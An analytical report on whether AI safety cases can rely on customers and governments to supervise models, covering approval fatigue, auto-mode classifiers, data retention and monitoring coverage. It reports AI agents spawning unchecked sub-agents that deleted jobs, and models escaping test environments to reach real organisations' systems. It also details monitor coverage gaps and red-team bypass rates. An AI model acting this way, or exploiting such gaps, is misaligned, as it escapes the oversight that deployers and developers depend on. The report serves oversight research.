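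None of the thirteen claims concerns how vigilant other AI developers are. Evidence that engineers at rival laboratories rarely read Claude's reasoning would seriously undermine a moderate mitigation, but it would not match any event in the table. The table also has no entry for the ban on building competing models. Anthropic wrote down these assumptions about outsiders without deciding what would make it abandon them.

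It did better with governments, and the event it chose is broad in that the language model need not be Claude. If a government uses Claude for routine correspondence but hands its strategic decisions to another company's model, that counts, presumably because Claude might be given such decisions next.

It is hard to establish whether any government reached that point in 2026. Governments certainly use Claude. Anthropic expected major governments to use Opus 4.6 to a substantial degree, and its company-wide Risk Report of February 2026 separately covers Claude Gov, a variant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But contracts, pilots and large numbers of users show only that officials have the model. To show that it could heavily influence high-stakes decisions, someone would need to know how much of the advice reaching senior officials it drafts, and whether anyone checks that advice against other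 sources. Governments have little reason to publish this about their most sensitive work. Anthropic says its own visibility is also limited, so a government could reach that point without the company finding out.

### From February to August

The company-wide report of February repeated both outside pathways. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, dropped them. It concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model that the company had given to a small set of outside customers. Anthropic reasoned that because the model was not on general release, the risk from outside use was low enough to leave out of the report.

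This restricts the argument's scope in a way that broadly matches what Anthropic was offering at the time, as it should. But coverage has to be weighted by danger rather than measured by the number of customers. A developer that reserves a powerful model for selected organisations may well select ones with important systems, and twenty such customers could matter more than a million people asking for recipes. Anthropic does not say what the chosen customers were doing with the model or how they supervised it.

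Anthropic also changed what it counts as a threat in April. In February it had included "more innocent mistakes" made in high-stakes situations, but in April and again in August it excluded honest mistakes, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He objects that carelessness can do much the same damage as malice. The exclusion matters a good deal for outside use, because most deployers are much more likely to face a mistaken command than a scheming model. A deployer may read that the risk is low without realising that the estimate leaves out the most common kind of accident.

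In August outside use came back, in a more formal argument. Anthropic now splits the expected harm from each kind of misalignment into three factors, which can be written as follows:

Expected harm = p × H × u

Here p is the chance that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm it would be expected to cause without mitigation, and u is the fraction of that harm that remains after mitigation. The value of p depends mainly on the model, while H depends partly on how much power the deployer has given the model. The value of u depends on who is watching the model and what they can do about the misalignment. For the simple monitor in the previous section, u would equal 1 − c·d.

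For most threats inside the company, Anthropic expects to stop a misaligned model because the model would probably make many attempts before it caused a catastrophe. Many of those attempts would be visible to a monitor, at least one would raise the alarm, and Anthropic would then step in.

The figures in the February report show why repetition helps. For more than 90 per cent of staff, an automated monitor ran on at least 10 per cent of code edits and commands. In one test on artificial examples it caught 91 per cent of attacks. If those figures held for real attempts, each attempt would have roughly an 8 per cent chance of raising an alert, and fifty independent attempts would have nearly a 99 per cent chance of raising at least one. (An alert must still survive several rounds of filtering before a researcher reads it.)

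When a model is used outside Anthropic, the company learns of an attempt only if the customer notices it and reports it. Suppose, for illustration, that customers notice one attempt in five and report one in ten of those they notice. Anthropic would then hear of 2 per cent of attempts, and if there were fifty attempts, it would have a 64 per cent chance of hearing about at least one. The attempts may also be spread across fifty organisations, each of which sees one odd event and dismisses it.

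Anthropic seems to recognise the difference. In claims 5.1 to 5.3 of the August report, which deal with internal use and with deliberate underperformance, it judges that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". In claim 5.4, which deals with external use, it judges that the harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also considers this harm less likely than harm from internal use, on the grounds that external use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. Anthropic defends claim 5.1 in about six pages and claim 5.4 in about one.

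These four claims support a broader one, that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is likely to be mitigated. The broader claim can be true even though one of the four is weaker, provided that outside use contributes little of the harm. Suppose that safeguards prevent 80 per cent of the expected harm inside Anthropic and 55 per cent outside it. They then prevent 77.5 per cent overall if outside use accounts for a tenth of the harm, and 67.5 per cent if it accounts for half. The broader claim therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's comparison between internal and external use, which is a premise about how other organisations behave.

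How believable the premise is depends on the model. The August analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2. Only Anthropic uses Model 2, so the premise is true of it by definition. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, but the same underlying model is on general sale as Claude Fable 5. Fable's additional safeguards are mostly aimed at misuse and would not necessarily stop it from sabotaging its deployer. The comparison of volume and caution therefore also needs evidence about Fable's customers.

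"More conservative" also describes the average customer. Most customers may well give Claude less freedom than Anthropic does, but a few may give it more. Those few matter most, for the same reason that unbelted drivers mattered in the seat belt studies.

In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from very low to low, mainly because of an episode of outside use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 with internet access and without its normal safeguards, and the model acted against real targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes best practices that the company now asks of organisations testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, because the incidents it had reported took place in third-party environments. These practices are in effect conditions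 of use, which Anthropic can negotiate much more easily with a short list of evaluators than with every company that buys access to Fable.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed several of these arguments, but it has been better able to judge Anthropic's models than the company's customers. For the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had removed from the public version. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) drew on the report, the model's system card (the developer's published test results), outside research, some non-public evidence from Anthropic, and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. These measurements help in judging whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a complicated act of sabotage, but not whether a civil servant would notice one.

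Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review of the August misalignment section relatively lightweight, and they had only Anthropic's report to work from. If Anthropic lacks data on how outsiders supervise Claude, the reviewers lack it too. Their agreement or disagreement with claim 5.4 would be a second opinion on the reasoning and would add no new facts about deployers.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from its models automating research in any field. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high, since a claim can be right and still lack support. The review shows that an outside reviewer can find a gap in the argument without resolving it. For outside use, resolving such a gap would require someone to examine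 the deployers.

Critics have paid more attention to Anthropic's internal safeguards. Mowshowitz disputes parts of claims 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 but does not discuss 5.4. He also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are representative enough to stand for the rest. He argues that Anthropic chose the pathways and then prepared a reply to each, so good replies are weak evidence about dangers it did not think of. This objection has some force outside the company, where two pathways have to represent every organisation that uses Claude.

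### Other developers

Google DeepMind excluded outside use from its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the previous section explained, it had little evidence to support even its reliance on Google's own teams. A company that can't document how its own staff supervise a model would struggle to make the same argument about its customers.

OpenAI came closest to making a safety argument that doesn't depend on the deployer. It based its claim about severe risks from the gpt-oss models on its own attempt to make the larger one dangerous, and didn't count the extra safeguards that some deployers will need. This approach works for a model that stays below the danger threshold even after an attacker's strongest efforts. For a model above the threshold, the same experiment would show that it is dangerous, and OpenAI would have to rely on controls.

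Meta, Microsoft and xAI have each published a safety framework, but there is less to examine in these because the deletion test applies to conclusions about a particular model in use, not to commitments to run tests. A framework can still rely implicitly on deployers, for instance by treating a published list of forbidden uses as a safeguard, but the reader cannot tell how much the company's estimate of risk depends on it.

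The reliance probably takes different forms at the three companies. Meta has released open-weight models, and it can't run its own controls on a copy that someone has downloaded. Microsoft sells access to other developers' models as well as its own, so another company's safety case sometimes assumes that Microsoft will be diligent. Mowshowitz relays a remark by Elon Musk that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, it is not obvious whose job it would be to write a safety case.

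Anthropic's openness is not typical of the industry. Outside researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

### The defence of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by pointing out that its critics learned of the gap from its own report. Anthropic states there that its automatic monitors do not cover external deployments, that it knows less about outside use, and that it thinks mitigation is less likely to succeed there, so a deployer who reads the report has fair warning.

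Anthropic's case rests mainly on the argument that the model has no dangerous goals to act on, rather than on deployers, and the model's tendencies go with it wherever it is used. Anthropic tests those tendencies before release with simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings and trial use. It also has experience with earlier models, which very large numbers of people have used with no sign of a serious attempt at sabotage.

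Outside use gets some scrutiny even without monitoring. Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any given time. It also expects to hear about a significant share of the most consequential incidents from the people affected, even where it has no monitor of its own. This is plausible for flagrant misbehaviour, since users complain loudly about much smaller problems.

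This is a good defence against the charge of concealment and a fairly good one on the substance, but it is weakest where the model's tendencies depend on its surroundings. Anthropic concedes that its case against context-dependent misalignment, in which a model pursues a dangerous goal only in certain situations, is somewhat weaker and depends more on which scenarios it tests. Other organisations' systems contain many situations that Anthropic has not tested and may not know about. If a government's unusual instructions set off behaviour that never appeared in Anthropic's tests, evidence about the model's general tendencies would be little help, and the government's own staff would have to notice the behaviour.

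The first claim in the August report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, has a similar problem. A model being bad at hiding its intentions is reassuring only where somebody is looking for them. Experts do this during Anthropic's tests, but after release there may be nobody looking.

Judged against the three ways of handling the careful-deployer assumption, these documents state most of their reliance on outsiders but give little evidence to support it. The exceptions in the following table are the claims that depend on the developer's own actions.

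| Document | Control or premise relied on | Who runs it | Is the reliance stated? | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report: rival developers | Operators notice revealing reasoning or odd actions | Other AI developers | Yes, rated moderate | Judgement, with no data on operators |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report: rival developers | Ban on building competing models | Anthropic, if customers comply | Yes, rated weak | None on compliance; privacy limits enforcement |
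| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report: governments | Operators notice odd recommendations | Governments | Yes, rated weak | Judgement, with no data on operators |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report: governments | Cautious adoption | Governments | Yes, with an event that would undermine it | General observations about governments and AI's reputation |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview update | Restricted release | Anthropic | Yes | The model was not on general release |
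| Anthropic, August 2026 report, claim 5.4 | Smaller and more conservative outside use, with some mitigation | Mostly outside organisations | Yes | About a page of argument |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case | Default human oversight | Google's own teams | Yes | A short paragraph without worked examples |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss model card: severe risks | None | Nobody | Not applicable | OpenAI's attempt to make the larger model dangerous |
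| OpenAI, gpt-oss model card: matching its own products' protections | Additional safeguards | Whoever runs the model | Yes, as a warning | None on whether deployers add them |

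## Human review in practice

Researchers have begun to collect the data on deployers' vigilance that Anthropic's reports lack, mostly from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents in large numbers. Programmers can test an agent's work and undo many of its mistakes, so human review should work at least as well for them as for anyone else.

### Nominal and effective review

Review is nominal if a person is asked to approve an action, and effective if that person also has the time, knowledge and information to recognise a bad action and the power to stop it. The insurer's clerk provides nominal review by clicking a button before each payment. The review is effective only if the clerk can open the policy, understand what it covers, spend more than a few seconds on each claim, and refuse a payment without getting into trouble for holding up the queue.

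A developer can often confirm nominal review from a product's settings. Effective review is harder to confirm because a log records careful and careless approvals in the same way. In the formula for remaining harm, nominal review counts towards coverage, but only effective review raises the detection rate.

Reviewers can easily lose their understanding of the work they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who admits to barely looking at raw code any more. Even an expert may lack the information needed to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the file contains.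 Reviewers also disagree about what counts as dangerous. When several of them labelled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement scored 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files, edit them and run commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it paused by default before running a command or changing a file and showed the user the proposed action. The user could approve, refuse, or tell it not to ask again about commands of that kind. Users could also write rules that allowed certain commands in advance, or bypass the prompts altogether.

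Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A user who approves everything makes the right choice the other 999 times, finishes sooner than someone who keeps stopping to read, and gets no hint of a problem until something breaks. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained about the constant interruptions, saying "Every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the paper's survey of 115 practitioners, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time.

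Extra prompts can make an agent less safe, because each one uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred. The second can be less safe, although most people would guess the opposite.

Many users get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command. Another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 cases and uninformative prompts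 to 31. Because all the reports describe failures, they cannot show how often automatic approval causes no problems.

In an appendix to its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that employees who review commands appear easy to fool, even with simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It attributes this to a "low level of user caution", which arises because almost none of the commands they review are malicious. Employees do still skim or read many commands. A developer would need a good reason to assume that its customers are more careful.

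### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company's August post on auto mode gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

Neither figure proves that reviewers are careless. If 97 per cent of prompts are for harmless commands, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent of prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that most are probably safe and routine. It contrasts the high approval rate with the 39 per cent of Claude's plans that users reject. But a plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one just because they prefer another design.

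Checking whether reviewers read commands carefully or approve them out of habit requires planting a dangerous command and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

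The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic was also defending a product decision. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss more than half of them.

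Developers who review code carefully are nearly as likely as others to approve an agent's actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review the code that agents write and approve the actions agents take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for everyone else was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so careful code review does not make up for careless approval.

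Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users probably hear about more incidents and grow more used to the prompts. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they count against the idea that deployers will take more care where more is at stake.

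Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

### Code review under pressure

Companies also review finished code before adding it to their products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. They reached the target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

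| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the first row and the growth in volume start from the same baseline, the number of pull requests that went without any human review each month rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers with twice the load and the same working day probably read less carefully, although a silent approval may still follow a careful reading.

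The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They would also miss the rare, serious events that safety cases are mostly about.

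He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that reviewers did not neglect changes for being AI-written. Those changes were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 per cent more comments. The problem was that the company was short of reviewers' time. A developer could therefore find that a customer's review was effective in a pilot but much less so a year later, after the agent had made everyone more productive.

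Habit may add to the effect of workload. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people working on public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and they made 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which fits habit better than a considered judgement that the code was better. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a similar rise in approval in the same dataset but only mixed evidence of habituation in the language of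 the reviews.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of respondents had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. This may be the only way to keep up. But if the AI that explains a change misses the same flaw as the AI that wrote it, the reviewer relying on the explanation will probably miss it too.

### Automation bias outside software

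Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for themselves. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while people without one missed 3 per cent. Adding an automated check before human review can therefore make the human review less reliable.

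The post also cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987, it paused so often for faults that operators got used to pressing P to proceed. Software errors then caused massive overdoses in six patients, and operators kept pressing P. We can't estimate a failure rate from these accidents, but they show that confirming can become a reflex even when the stakes are high.

Yan tested people without a professional software background in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some had a model review them, and others wrote rules in advance, such as rules about spending money or deleting things. Those who wrote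 rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which deferred the decision until the agent wanted to act. People then explicitly approved most of the overreach.

Accountability can help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But accountability doesn't give reviewers the time or information they lack. If an insurer makes a clerk answerable for every payment but sends the clerk 600 payments a day, the clerk still can't check them carefully, and the arrangement mainly gives the insurer someone to blame. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and concluded, according to the same blog post, that weak oversight mostly serves to satisfy procedure and shift blame.

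### Watching instead of approving

All this automatic approval may be compatible with good oversight, because a supervisor who follows the whole task and steps in when it goes wrong may protect the company better than one who clicks through every step.

The main evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API (the interface other companies use to build on its models). New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was above 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely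 need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and intervene when necessary.

Other surveys partly support this. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge.

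But Anthropic's averages do not show whether the users who approve everything are the same ones who interrupt. Some experienced users may watch closely while others leave the agent unattended. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 40 per cent of respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with closer approval or extra safeguards.

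Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption can also come too late, since Claude can delete a directory in less than a second. Staying attentive is hard during long turns, and the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

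Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. Claude Code's default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step, so part of the change over time reflects people adjusting the product to their taste. The data come from one company's models, and the findings about experience come almost entirely from software engineering. People in that field can test an agent's work before using it, but a clerk has no such test for whether a claim is genuine.

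The API data cover more industries but show less of what happens. Anthropic used Claude to judge, from the context of each tool call (a single action by an agent), whether a person was involved. Claude judged that a person was involved in 73 per cent of calls and that only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones. If complex tasks are also more dangerous, the average overstates how often people are involved in dangerous actions. Anthropic treats these shares as upper limits because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none, though some customers may also have reviewers later in the process whom Anthropic cannot see.

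Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A developer can build this behaviour into the model, so it works even when the customer is careless. But Claude usually stopped to offer a choice of approaches or to gather information, and only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. It cannot ask about a danger it has not recognised, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

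### How auto mode works

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier handles most approvals instead of the user. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud reseller, but planned to make it their default too.

Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without asking the classifier. Most other actions, including commands and attempts to send data elsewhere, go through a quick filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier evaluates it again, reasoning step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks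 for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude consults the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Its performance did not decline as sessions went on. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

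Anthropic had earlier tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude went further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

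Anthropic describes auto mode as a big improvement for people who were bypassing the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully reviewing every action. It still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results suggest that few people were reviewing actions carefully enough to be worse off with auto mode.

### Auto mode in a safety case

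Auto mode makes the control depend mostly on the user's settings rather than on their attention. Customers can switch it off, so a safety case needs evidence that they use it. Anthropic can count the sessions that use auto mode in its own logs and test how much the classifier catches, without having to estimate how attentive users are.

The remaining gap is likely to be among the users Anthropic was originally worried about, because users who had already set their own default kept it, including those who had chosen to bypass all checks. For the invented coding agent, whose developer allows 10 serious incidents a year, human approval at the testers' rate would leave 86 of the original 100 incidents. Auto mode would leave 11 if everyone used it, and 33 if a quarter of the dangerous use remained in bypass mode.

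The classifier also fails differently from people. A tired user may miss a command that another user would catch, but a classifier's blind spot is present in every session, so an attacker who finds it can exploit it against many customers. In a two-week exercise by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, synthetic attacks initially got past the classifier 12 per cent of the time, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. When Anthropic described the system, the classifier was itself a Claude model. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one way for both to make the same mistake, but they may still share mistaken ideas about what is safe.

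A developer that adopts such a classifier should not also count human approval as a full safeguard for the same actions, because the human no longer sees most of them. The user now only sets the boundaries, judges the plan and handles the cases that Claude brings back. People may do this better than they handled hundreds of prompts, although Skitka's experiment gives some reason to expect them to relax because the classifier is there.

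The insurer benefits less from this than a software company does. The classifier, like Anthropic's misuse filters, could easily let through a payment that the policy does not cover, because the agent is allowed to make payments and the command is an ordinary one. Somebody still has to read the policy to catch the error.

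## Monitoring in practice

An insurer that can't check every payment in advance can still review payments afterwards, provided that someone keeps a record and someone reads it. Who can keep and read that record depends largely on how the insurer gets its model.

### Who can see what

When people use a developer's own app, the developer usually stores their conversations for a while. Anthropic, for example, keeps the inputs and outputs of its consumer plans. Companies that connect their software through the programming interface may want more privacy, and some negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer keeps nothing after answering a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff cannot review content covered by such agreements, and its existing automated safety checks look at each exchange separately.

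Checks on single exchanges miss anything that shows up only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that attackers have used stolen accounts against the customers they stole them from, and that Anthropic caught several of these attackers only by comparing many requests over time. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

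In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. Automated systems scan the retained data, and a small group of approved staff can read what the systems flag. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use.

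Within three months Anthropic had partly given way. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default, but for a limited period eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control and decide who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic's real-time filters apply to all traffic in either case.

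OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's exchanges, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to enforce its rules, but it can't find out what happened unless the customer chooses to share the content. The deletion test therefore leaves the detection in place but removes the investigation. A developer whose safety case relies on both needs evidence that customers follow up on their alerts.

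When Google resells Claude, it keeps the retained data itself, as AWS does with Amazon Bedrock. But AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data. Two insurers could therefore both get Claude through Amazon but have different companies monitoring their agents.

With open weights, the developer sees nothing after the download. Whoever runs the model is the only party that can monitor it.

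| Arrangement | What the developer can examine | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Each exchange, and patterns across exchanges | Developer |
| Programming interface with retention | The same | Developer |
| Zero data retention | Each exchange as it passes, by automated checks | Customer, if it keeps one |
| Monitoring data under the customer's control | Automated alerts, and content if the customer shares it | Customer |
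| Resale through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | No retained exchanges, unless the cloud company shares them | Cloud company |
| Open weights on private machines | Nothing | Whoever runs the model, if they keep one |

Even a developer that retains everything can read only what goes into the model and what comes out, including an agent's commands and any results that return to the model. Unlike the insurer, it can't see the network traffic of a program that the agent has started, a policy document that the agent never opened, or whether a payment reached the right person.

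Developers also look mainly for the things they are worried about. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on people who had abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show that this kind of monitoring does find misuse, but it is not aimed at honest mistakes. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* advises companies that they still need their own safeguards for "anything your organization wants to detect or prevent". Forrester, a consultancy, sells such advice, but it is right on this point.

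### How much deployers look

There is much less evidence about how deployers monitor agents than about how they approve agents' actions. Surveys of practitioners describe what individuals do, so they could miss the work of any security team that monitors the same agents.

The main figures for whole companies come from Veeam, a software company that sells data protection. Gibson (2026), in *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis*, reports Veeam's research on organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Seventy per cent admitted that automated AI workflows were handling sensitive company data "without full oversight". The figure was 81 per cent in Germany and 75 per cent in the UK. Across the region, 67 per cent said employees were creating autonomous workflows that the IT department could not fully track, a form of shadow AI.

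Veeam benefits from alarming answers, and the wording of the question makes them likely. A company that keeps no logs and a company with one unwatched workflow among a thousand could both truthfully say they lack "full" oversight, which would put both in the 70 per cent. The survey also counts organisations rather than dangerous use, so subtracting 70 from 100 doesn't give a figure for coverage. It does suggest that many companies don't know their own coverage, in which case a developer has little hope of learning it from them.

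Anthropic, which runs its own agents on a large scale, is the best-documented deployer. According to the blog post, the August Risk Report lists how much of the company's internal traffic two automated monitors examined after the fact. One monitor examines only the model's outputs, while the other also examines its inputs.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
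| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the system doesn't cover all its use of agents. A METR employee who spent three weeks testing it found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. By the end of August Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents.

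An accident inside Anthropic shows what can happen when monitoring has gaps. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the company's logging nor its automated monitoring covered this employee. The agent started several other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

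Anthropic has a research team devoted to controlling AI, and it doesn't pay retail prices to run a Claude model as a monitor. Most deployers have neither advantage, but they have far less to monitor. For example, an insurer with one agent and 600 payments a day could record every action and examine a decent sample.

### A test environment left open

Outside evaluators ought to be among the most careful deployers, because their job is to find out how dangerous new models are. In 2026, several of them and the developers that employed them failed to notice what the models were doing.

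On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs.

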